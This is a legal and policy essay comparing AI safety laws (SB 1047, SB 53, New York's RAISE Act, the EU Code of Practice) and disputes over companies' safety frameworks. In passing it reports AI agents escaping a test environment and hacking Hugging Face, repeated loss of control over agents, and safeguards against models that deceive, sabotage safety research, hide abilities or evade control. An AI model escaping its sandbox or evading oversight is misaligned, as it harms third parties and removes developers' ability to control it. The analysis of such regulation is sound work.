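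Economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. If the delay would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent, it would prevent $150 million of expected harm, which is less than the delay costs, so the company may release the model now. If the delay would cut the chance to 0.05 percent, it would prevent $225 million, which is more than the delay costs, so the company should wait. Lawyers could not tell these two cases apart, and engineers probably could not either.

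A court might instead ask what other developers do, which is usually easier to find out. Korobkin's example is a manufacturer that wants to put a by-product in a landfill near some houses. Under a cost-benefit test, it has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. Under a commercial-practice test, it only has to find out how similar firms dispose of theirs. SB 1047's third factor pointed towards commercial practice, while the first and fourth left room for a cost-benefit judgment.

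Matching its rivals would not have proved that the company had taken reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes the case as a mainstay of first-year law courses. Frontier developers would also have seen only part of their rivals' work, because the bill would have let companies redact their published protocols.

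The lawyer would also have had to consider whether a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download. Brookings thought a jury might, since people could strip the safeguards from open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Someone would have had to judge whether the model had "materially enabled" an attack or only repeated what the attacker could have read in a library.

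Outside auditors would have faced the same difficulty before any court did. Anthropic (2024) noted in August that auditors had to measure compliance with all of the bill's requirements, including the "reasonable care" language.

### Too much care, or too little

Craswell and Calfee's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, started from the observation that people rarely know in advance exactly what the law requires. Their analysis, published in 1986, showed that this uncertainty can lead people to overcomply or undercomply.

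A developer is about to release a model that might cause a $1 billion accident. If it spends $6 million on care, the chance of the accident is 1.7 percent. Spending $8 million lowers the chance to 1.25 percent, $10 million to 1 percent, and $12 million to 0.85 percent. The sum of spending and expected harm is lowest at $10 million, so that level is best for society. If the accident happens and a court finds that the developer took less than reasonable care, the developer pays for all of the harm.

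| Spending on care | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Developer's cost if the court will certainly require $10m | Developer's cost under mild uncertainty | Developer's cost under wide uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | $17m | $23m | $23m | $23m | $15.9m |
| $8m | $12.5m | $20.5m | $20.5m | $19.3m | $14.8m |
| $10m | $10m | $20m | $10m | $15m | $15m |
| $12m | $8.5m | $20.5m | $12m | $12.9m | $15.9m |

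When the developer knows that the court will require $10 million of spending on safety, it spends exactly that. Under mild uncertainty, the court will probably require something close to $10 million. A developer that spends $6 million is certain to be found careless, and the chance falls to 90 percent at $8 million, 50 percent at $10 million and 10 percent at $12 million. The developer now spends $12 million, because the last $2 million cuts its chance of losing in court by 40 percentage points. That $2 million buys mainly legal protection, since it prevents only $1.5 million of expected harm.

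Under wide uncertainty, the court's view could fall almost anywhere, so taking more care barely lowers the developer's chance of losing, which is 58 percent at $6 million and falls to 54, 50 and 46 percent as spending rises. The developer also expects to escape paying about half the time whatever it does, so it counts only about half of the harm when deciding how much to spend. It spends $8 million, which is too little.

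The example assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose it has only $300 million, and loses that much if a court finds it careless. It would still spend $10 million on care if it knew that this would spare it from liability. But even mild uncertainty would now lead it to spend only $6 million, because it would rather risk an expected loss of $5.1 million than spend more on care that might not protect it. The margin is narrow, but it matters for catastrophes, which can easily cost more than a company owns. A clear requirement keeps more of its force than a vague one against a company that could not pay for the harm.

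The effect of uncertainty also depends on the measure of damages. A reference entry at FindLaw distinguishes analyses of legal error by whether a careless party must also pay for harm that proper care would not have prevented. If the developer pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, raising its spending on care from $10 million to $12 million can never save it more than $1.5 million in damages, so it will not overspend, and uncertainty leads only to too little care.

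It is hard to say how much uncertainty SB 1047 would have created. A large, cautious company comparing its protocol with its rivals' might have faced mild uncertainty and spent heavily. A company releasing a model with abilities nobody had seen before would have faced wide uncertainty, and its lawyers might not have helped much. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time.

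### Would the courts have settled it?

The usual hope is that courts will turn a vague duty into rules as they decide cases. In the cost model, a single binding judgment can remove much of the expense of a standard. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, described this process in accident law. Judges first let juries decide each case under the general duty, then learn from the verdicts which precautions make sense, and eventually decide such cases themselves.

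This requires cases, and SB 1047 would have produced very few. In the earlier example, eight developers that each release a model every month cause about one harm a year. If the Attorney General brings suit for half of these harms and nine suits in ten settle, a court decides one case for every twenty harms, or about one every 21 years. These figures are invented, and critical harm as the bill defined it should be far rarer. Even then, a trial verdict would not bind other courts, so developers would have had to wait for an appellate decision.

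There may be somewhat more cases than this. Korobkin notes that opposing parties tend to settle when they agree about the likely result, so a vague duty should send more disputes to trial. A suit to stop an imminent catastrophe could also produce a ruling before any harm occurs. But a frontier developer has strong reasons to settle, because a trial could expose its technical secrets and a ruling against it would also apply to its future releases.

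A single judgment would also settle only a small part of the duty. For example, a ruling that a developer should have tested whether its model could help with pathogens would leave open how well the developer had to guard that model against theft.

Courts hear negligence cases about AI under ordinary law. Hurwitz and Lu discuss litigation over the chatbot company Character.AI and over Tesla's driving software. These cases could supply some principles on testing and warnings, but they will probably be less useful for weapons or autonomous sabotage, where the precautions are different and the evidence is often secret.

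Even a steady supply of cases might not produce stable rules. In *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, Johnston (1991) noted that Holmes expected rules to become ever more detailed, while the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn expected open balancing of the relevant considerations to make law more predictable. Johnston thought Llewellyn had better predicted the form the law would take, since balancing tests had replaced firm rules in many fields, but the law had not become much more predictable. Legislatures had meanwhile begun to shield some defendants, such as company directors and city governments, from vague duties.

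Johnston's model predicts "ceaseless oscillation, from rules to balancing and back again". Uncertainty affects how people behave, their behaviour affects which disputes reach court, and those disputes lead courts to change the law again. This suggests that a rule for frontier AI drawn from one early case might not last, because a court could easily return to a general reasonableness standard when the next AI model fails in a different way.

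Hindsight would make the first cases especially hard to predict. People who know an event happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and Korobkin counts this among the biases that may affect rules and standards differently. A judge applying a rule only has to find out whether the developer ran the listed tests, while a jury applying reasonable care after a pandemic has to set aside its knowledge of the pandemic and decide whether an odd result in one of thousands of tests should have stopped the release.

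In the example above, a jury that always found carelessness after an accident would make the developer pay for every harm. A developer that could pay in full would then spend the right amount, $10 million, because it would bear the whole cost of its decision. One with only $300 million would spend $6 million. Hindsight is most harmful when a jury might go either way, because companies then buy extra paperwork that might persuade it, whether or not the paperwork makes models safer.

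### Technical standards as evidence

Technical standards from bodies such as ISO could give a developer more guidance than a handful of court judgments would. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other reputable bodies, but it would not have made following them a defence.

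Courts have generally treated technical standards in the same way. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms, and found that compliance with a technical standard was almost never conclusive and that non-compliance rarely proved fault by itself. Courts asked what the technical standard was supposed to prove, whether it applied to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. Much of the argument was about whether a jury should hear the evidence at all. The survey covers fairly few cases and leaves out the many disputes that settled.

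Hurwitz and Lu expect technical standards for AI to carry even less authority at first, because standards bodies are writing them before engineers have agreed on practices or seen many accidents. An expert witness could still use such a standard to show that a safer method existed and that the developer could have adopted it. A company's internal policies can also serve as evidence, so a developer that ignored its own safety protocol would be in a weak position even without SB 1047's second factor.

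A legislature can give technical standards more force by making compliance with them a safe harbour. Without a safe harbour, the standards mainly narrow the range of legal outcomes a lawyer has to consider. This narrowing should help most where uncertainty is wide and developers take too little care. Where uncertainty is already mild, developers may spend more on exceeding the published standards.

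### The case for the duty

These problems are serious, but a detailed rule would have caused worse ones in 2024. Anthropic described safety protocols as "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive law could lock the industry into poor practices. An agency that drew up a list of tests would have had to choose from methods that were only months old. A duty of care lets developers improve their methods without waiting for an official to amend the list.

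A duty of care also covers conduct that a law's drafters did not foresee. For example, a law might require developers to check whether a model answers dangerous questions about pathogens. A user could still get the same help by splitting one dangerous question into fifty harmless ones and giving each to a different copy of the model. A developer that discovered this and released the model anyway would have complied with that law, but under SB 1047 it would have had to explain why a reasonable company would do the same.

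Reasonable care also gives companies no numerical line to approach, unlike the 90 percent limit for leases. A protocol that falls just short of adequate is still inadequate. Companies would have found other ways to protect themselves, for example by not looking for dangerous abilities that they would then have had to fix. The bill addressed some of this, because the fourth factor counted poor investigation against the developer and the record-keeping duties preserved the evidence.

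The duty can also suit different kinds of developers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, while one that publishes the weights cannot. The second company therefore needs more confidence that its model is safe before releasing it, and a single list of precautions would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But each company has to work out its own obligations, and a small developer has less money for that than a large one.

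Brookings also argues in the bill's favour that existing negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 mostly clarified what they owed. This is only partly right. The bill would have made clear that developers had to guard against misuse by strangers, whereas Anthropic's letter compared AI with laptops, whose makers are not responsible when a terrorist uses one to plan an attack. The bill would also have given a public official the power to sue. Both changes matter most for catastrophes, where victims may be too numerous or too badly harmed to bring effective claims themselves.

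My reading of the evidence favours a narrower use of the duty than the bill proposed, as a backstop behind more specific obligations.

The specific obligations would govern developers' conduct in ordinary cases, and the duty of care would apply where those obligations plainly failed to cover a danger.

### The veto and what followed

Newsom's reasons had little to do with any of this. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict requirements to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

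Governor Newsom's veto message did not mention reasonable care. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked for a law that was based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. He criticised the bill's compute threshold, though the duty of reasonable care was arguably the part best able to keep pace. Yet SB 53, the successor he signed in 2025, kept a compute threshold and dropped the general duty of care.

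New York made a similar choice. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer contains that ban.

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI Act that required the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A developer that met the Act's more specific duties, such as documenting a system's known risks, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. SB 1047 offered no such presumption. Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and lawmakers have since reconsidered the duty itself.

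Frontier developers are still subject to ordinary negligence law. If a model contributes to a disaster in a state with no special duty of care, victims can sue, and a court will have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

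## A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, rather than imposing a general duty of reasonable care. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same requirement from 1 January 2027. Both laws specify which topics a framework must cover, but each developer decides how much safety to promise.

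### What the two laws require

Both laws concern "catastrophic risk". The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

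A developer that passes the compute and revenue tests has to describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics:

- using national and international technical standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
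- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model differs enough to need a new public report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens;
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

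SB 53 sets no level of safety for any of these topics. A company could write, for example, that it consults outside assessors whenever its chief executive thinks they would help. That would describe its approach to the topic, though a court might find the answer too thin. The legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but only in an opening statement of intent, which imposes no duty.

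The amended RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Describe its approach to ten topics | Describe in detail how it handles the same ten | What to promise on each topic |
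| Review the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | Whether anything needs to change |
| Announce material changes | Within 30 days, with a justification | Within 30 days, with a justification | What to change, and why |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | When a modified model counts as new |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to | Which risks to assess, and how |
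| Comply with the framework | Penalty of up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | How demanding the framework is |

The 30-day deadline is a clear rule, but SB 53 does not specify which version of the framework binds the developer in the meantime. Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its framework on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. It would have to publish a report on the model by Tuesday, summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Both laws also forbid materially misleading statements about compliance, so the company might have to reveal the change early, but neither law prevents it from making the change.

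Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and are much smaller than SB 1047's could have been. SB 53 leaves open what counts as one violation. If a developer released five models without a test it had promised to run, a court might set the maximum at $1 million or $5 million.

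The Attorney General can read the published documents, but many commitments concern what happens inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on critical safety incidents and report violations, and it requires large developers to give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. Those employees are probably the state's best source on whether a developer keeps its commitments about internal conduct.

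New York's RAISE Act leaves penalties for breaking a framework to the state Attorney General and creates no right for private parties to sue. It also sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the Act, and large developers will share the cost. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts or pay $1,000 for each day it is missing, a duty that is about as close to a pure rule as either law gets.

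### The developer as rule-maker

Under Kaplow's definition, a framework can contain both rules and standards. A promise to run five named tests before every release is a rule, while a promise to run "appropriate" tests is a standard. SB 53 lets each developer choose between a rule and a standard on each topic.

This saves the state most of the promulgation cost. In the earlier example, an agency's list of tests was too expensive because it needed frequent rewriting. In SB 53, the legislature wrote a list of ten topics once. Developers pay for the research, much of which they had already done, and can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law.

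Firms can also choose different precautions, as they could have under SB 1047's duty of care. The policy writer Dean Ball, cited in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, has called SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices.

Some of the saving is lost in enforcement. A common rule would need interpreting only once, but each framework applies to a single company, so a judgment on the meaning of OpenAI's framework would settle little about Google's. With eight developers, the state's lawyers have to learn eight documents, any of which may change during an investigation.

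The state also gives up control over the framework's content. A rule is more likely to produce the results the lawmaker wanted if its author wants them too. A developer does not want its model to cause a disaster, but it would bear only part of the harm and the whole cost of delaying a release. It will therefore tend to promise less caution than the legislature would have required, even if it knows far more about the risks.

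### What a precise promise costs

A developer that writes a precise framework also gives the Attorney General more potential violations to find. Suppose a company is considering a promise not to release any model with a certain dangerous ability until a particular safeguard works. The promise would earn trust from customers and staff worth $5 million to the company, but there is a 10 percent chance that keeping it would one day delay a release, at a cost of $200 million. A vaguer promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be worth only $2 million but would never delay a release.

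If the delay becomes necessary, the company will either accept it or break the promise, whichever is cheaper. The cost of breaking the promise includes the likely penalty, legal fees and bad publicity.

| Cost of breaking the promise | What the company does if a delay is needed | Average cost of making the promise | Net value of the precise promise | Which promise the company prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
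| $1m | Breaks it | $0.1m | $4.9m | Precise |
| $20m | Breaks it | $2m | $3m | Precise |
| $40m | Breaks it | $4m | $1m | Vague |
| $300m | Would keep it | $20m | –$15m | Vague |

No penalty leads the company to both make the precise promise and keep it. When penalties are small, it makes the precise promise and breaks it, and once breaking it would cost more than $30 million, the company makes the vague promise instead. Raising penalties alone would therefore make frameworks vaguer. A company will make the precise promise and keep it only if the promise is worth more than $22 million to it, which is the $20 million average cost of keeping it plus the $2 million the company would gain from the vague version.

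Penalties may still help by making promises more believable. Customers may value a promise at $25 million instead of $5 million if they know the company faces a large penalty for breaking it. A legislature could also require every framework to contain the promise, but it would then have to work out what to require and bear the promulgation cost that SB 53 avoids.

A company can also revise its framework. If announcing a weaker version costs it only $1 million in bad publicity, it will do so whenever it faces a delay, and will never pay the penalty for breaking the old version. Even with a $300 million penalty, it would then still be in the first row of the table, making precise promises and withdrawing them once they become expensive.

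### Anthropic's two documents

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain ability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

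Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, reports the reasons two people at Anthropic gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version put enormous pressure on staff to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

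Kaplan's reason fits the example above, since how much a company loses by pausing depends on whether its rivals pause too. Karnofsky's resembles the problem with lease accounting, where a company could avoid a precise limit by choosing a slightly longer estimate of a machine's life. A precise promise creates an incentive to skew the measurement that triggers it, particularly if the company does the measuring.

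Gallagher quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced returns, so even a company that began with good intentions would come under pressure to drop them.

The change probably had no consequence under SB 53. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect in January 2026 and designated it for legal compliance. That framework sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The state could thus enforce a document much less detailed than the policy Anthropic treated as voluntary. Even if the detailed policy had been binding, the company could have changed it by publishing the new version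 and a justification within 30 days.

The compliance document is better evidence of the incentive to write vaguely than version 3.0 is. Kaplan blamed competition for the dropped pledge and gave no sign that Anthropic feared a penalty under SB 53. But Anthropic wrote the compliance document for the law, and promised less in it. SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, so its lawyers were probably more worried about litigation and publicity than about the fine. A more charitable reading is that a company may publish more ambitious goals if it can keep them in a document it is free to revise. If the law had allowed Anthropic only one document, it might have published only the thin one.

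Keeping two documents may not work legally. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Attorney General could argue that the detailed policy meets that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 also bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, even outside the framework. A company that quietly ignored a "voluntary" policy it still advertised could therefore violate SB 53 without breaking its official framework.

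### OpenAI and the wording it called ambiguous

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how dangerous their abilities are. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, described this as the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards.

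Days later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, intended to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before the release.

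OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

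Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

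The critics have the better argument on timing. OpenAI published its narrower reading together with the model, and a company that interprets its framework when it releases a model can exempt itself from the framework without formally revising it. But the dispute does not establish a violation. No one in government publicly judged the wording, and most of the people outside OpenAI who did were already critics of the industry.

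A court would have little guidance on how to read the framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The same approach here would give developers a reason to write clearly, but it might also encourage them to leave out any sentence that a critic could read broadly. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. OpenAI's reading might therefore excuse what it wrote about its safeguards, but not the absence of those safeguards.

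The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the framework's criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity ability, which would have required safeguards before development could continue. The model was still inside the company, so outsiders learned only through the incident that this commitment might have applied.

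### Which promises an outsider could check

Gallagher describes commitments from four companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025 and early 2026. The commitments vary a good deal in how easily an outsider could tell whether the company had kept them.

| Company | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to release a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | The score, when published, against the limit |
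| Google | To run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Whether published test scores have jumped, but not whether Google considers the jump material |
| OpenAI | To add special safeguards when a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity | The rating, if OpenAI announces it, but not how well the safeguards work |
| Anthropic (compliance document) | To sort risks into tiers | Hardly anything, because no particular safeguard follows from a tier |

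Even the commitment that was easiest to check led to a dispute. xAI published its 50 percent limit in August 2025, and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be more dangerous with a coding agent, which acts on its own. The limit was precise, but which models it covered was open to argument. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That resembles a lease designed to come in at 89 percent of an asset's value, though one score is not enough to tell whether xAI aimed for it.

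Google's case depended on what counted as a new model. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini mode for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

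SB 53 requires a public report for every new or "substantially modified" model. The developer helps to define the trigger for this apparent timing rule, because its framework has to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A legislature could replace "substantially modified" with something outsiders can see, such as a rise of a given size on a named public test, but companies would then have a reason to choose which tests to publish, as lessees chose their interest rates.

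Gallagher would prefer an independent body, like the FASB in accounting, to write the requirements, since no company should write the rules that auditors hold it to. Independence would remove the incentive to write vague rules, but companies would still look for loopholes in precise ones, as they did with the independent FASB's 90 percent limit for leases.

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

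Failing to follow one's own policies is close to what SB 53 penalises. But according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's two claims come from older and broader laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance. Both are largely standards, so a court will have to decide after the fact whether OpenAI's testing was unfair and whether its potential harm outweighed its social value. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim, as an unlawful practice.

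The penalties are not an obvious reason to prefer the older laws. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so a defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would pay $200,000, although the court might count very differently. The other remedies matter more. The state wants orders that change how OpenAI tests its models and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

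An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Private groups have taken a similar route. Four days before the state's suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can recover.

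These cases are possible because a framework is not a safe harbour. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to a developer's duties under other laws, so a company that follows its framework fully can still face a claim for negligence, nuisance or unfair competition. This limits what a company gains by writing a weak framework. A vague one reduces the risk of an SB 53 penalty but will not help convince a court that the company behaved reasonably.

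The state also alleges in its suit that OpenAI's public assurances about its safeguards were misleading. Companies may respond by keeping their promises more carefully or by making fewer of them, and the earlier example suggests they will make fewer where promises are expensive to keep. The suit does more than SB 53's small penalties to discourage companies from making promises in any document.

### Amendment and pre-emption

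After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that evade their developer's own controls.

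OpenAI could have put both commitments in its own framework without any change in the law. An amendment would also bind its competitors, which would remove the disadvantage that Kaplan described. Companies may therefore support a common requirement that they would not promise to meet alone, and this is more useful the more dangerous the practice is. The legislature's wording would still matter. "Monitor for serious incidents" would let the developer decide how closely to look, while a duty to record every agent's network connections would be easy to check but might soon be out of date. Governor Newsom signed two further AI safety bills in autumn 2026, which mainly concern outside checks.

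The White House has been trying to limit state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis from April, describes an executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". It identifies the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to pre-empt (override) state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

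An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but a federal law could, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to three federal attempts to prevent state regulation of AI, all of which Bonta opposed. The threat of pre-emption also affects the form of the duty, because a developer that expects Congress to override the state laws has less reason to invest in a detailed framework, and a state has less reason to spend money working out minimum requirements.

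Some members of Congress have proposed a more demanding version of the same duty. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, would require licensed private bodies to assess the "adequacy" of the largest developers' frameworks. Neither state law includes such a test. The bill would subject the developer's own rules to a standard, because someone other than the developer would have to judge whether they were good enough.

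New York has a more modest way to tighten its version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's briefing, advises companies to prepare their frameworks before enforcement begins in January 2027. The new state office can then write regulations to implement the Act and require developers to send it their frameworks. It could also try to define what it means to describe a safeguard "in detail", for example by requiring each framework to name the test, the result that triggers the safeguard and the person who decides. Developers would still choose their own level of safety, but they would find it much harder to defend a promise as ambiguous after releasing the model. The office would have to do some of the drafting that California left to the companies, and under the Act the companies would pay for that work.

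## A broad duty with a detailed code: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act imposes a few broad duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice explains in much more detail how to meet them. The EU asked a group of outside experts to draft the code before it began enforcing the Act, whereas New York's new office may one day tell developers what counts as a detailed safety framework. The code is optional, so a developer can either sign it or satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

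### Four open duties

The duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55*, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

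Article 55 is somewhat more definite than SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, because a developer that ran no tests would clearly violate it. But the legislators did not specify a testing protocol, who should do the testing, or how long it should take. A developer relying only on Article 55 would have to guess whether a weekend of testing by its own staff was enough.

### What the experts wrote

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They started in October 2024 and published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55.

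That chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains four appendices and ten commitments, which are divided into 32 measures. A company that signs it promises to write a safety framework and follow it. For each model, the company must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. The remaining commitments cover safeguards, security, reports to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), responsibilities within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

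Like SB 53, the code lets the developer decide how much risk is too much, but it limits how vague the developer's criteria can be. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards for each tier, and it may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The AI Office also gets the complete framework, whereas California's law lets developers redact the version they publish.

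The code is most exact about paperwork. A signatory has five business days to send the AI Office a new framework. It must also supply a report on each model by the day of release, although the AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. For its most capable models, the company usually has to update the report every six months.

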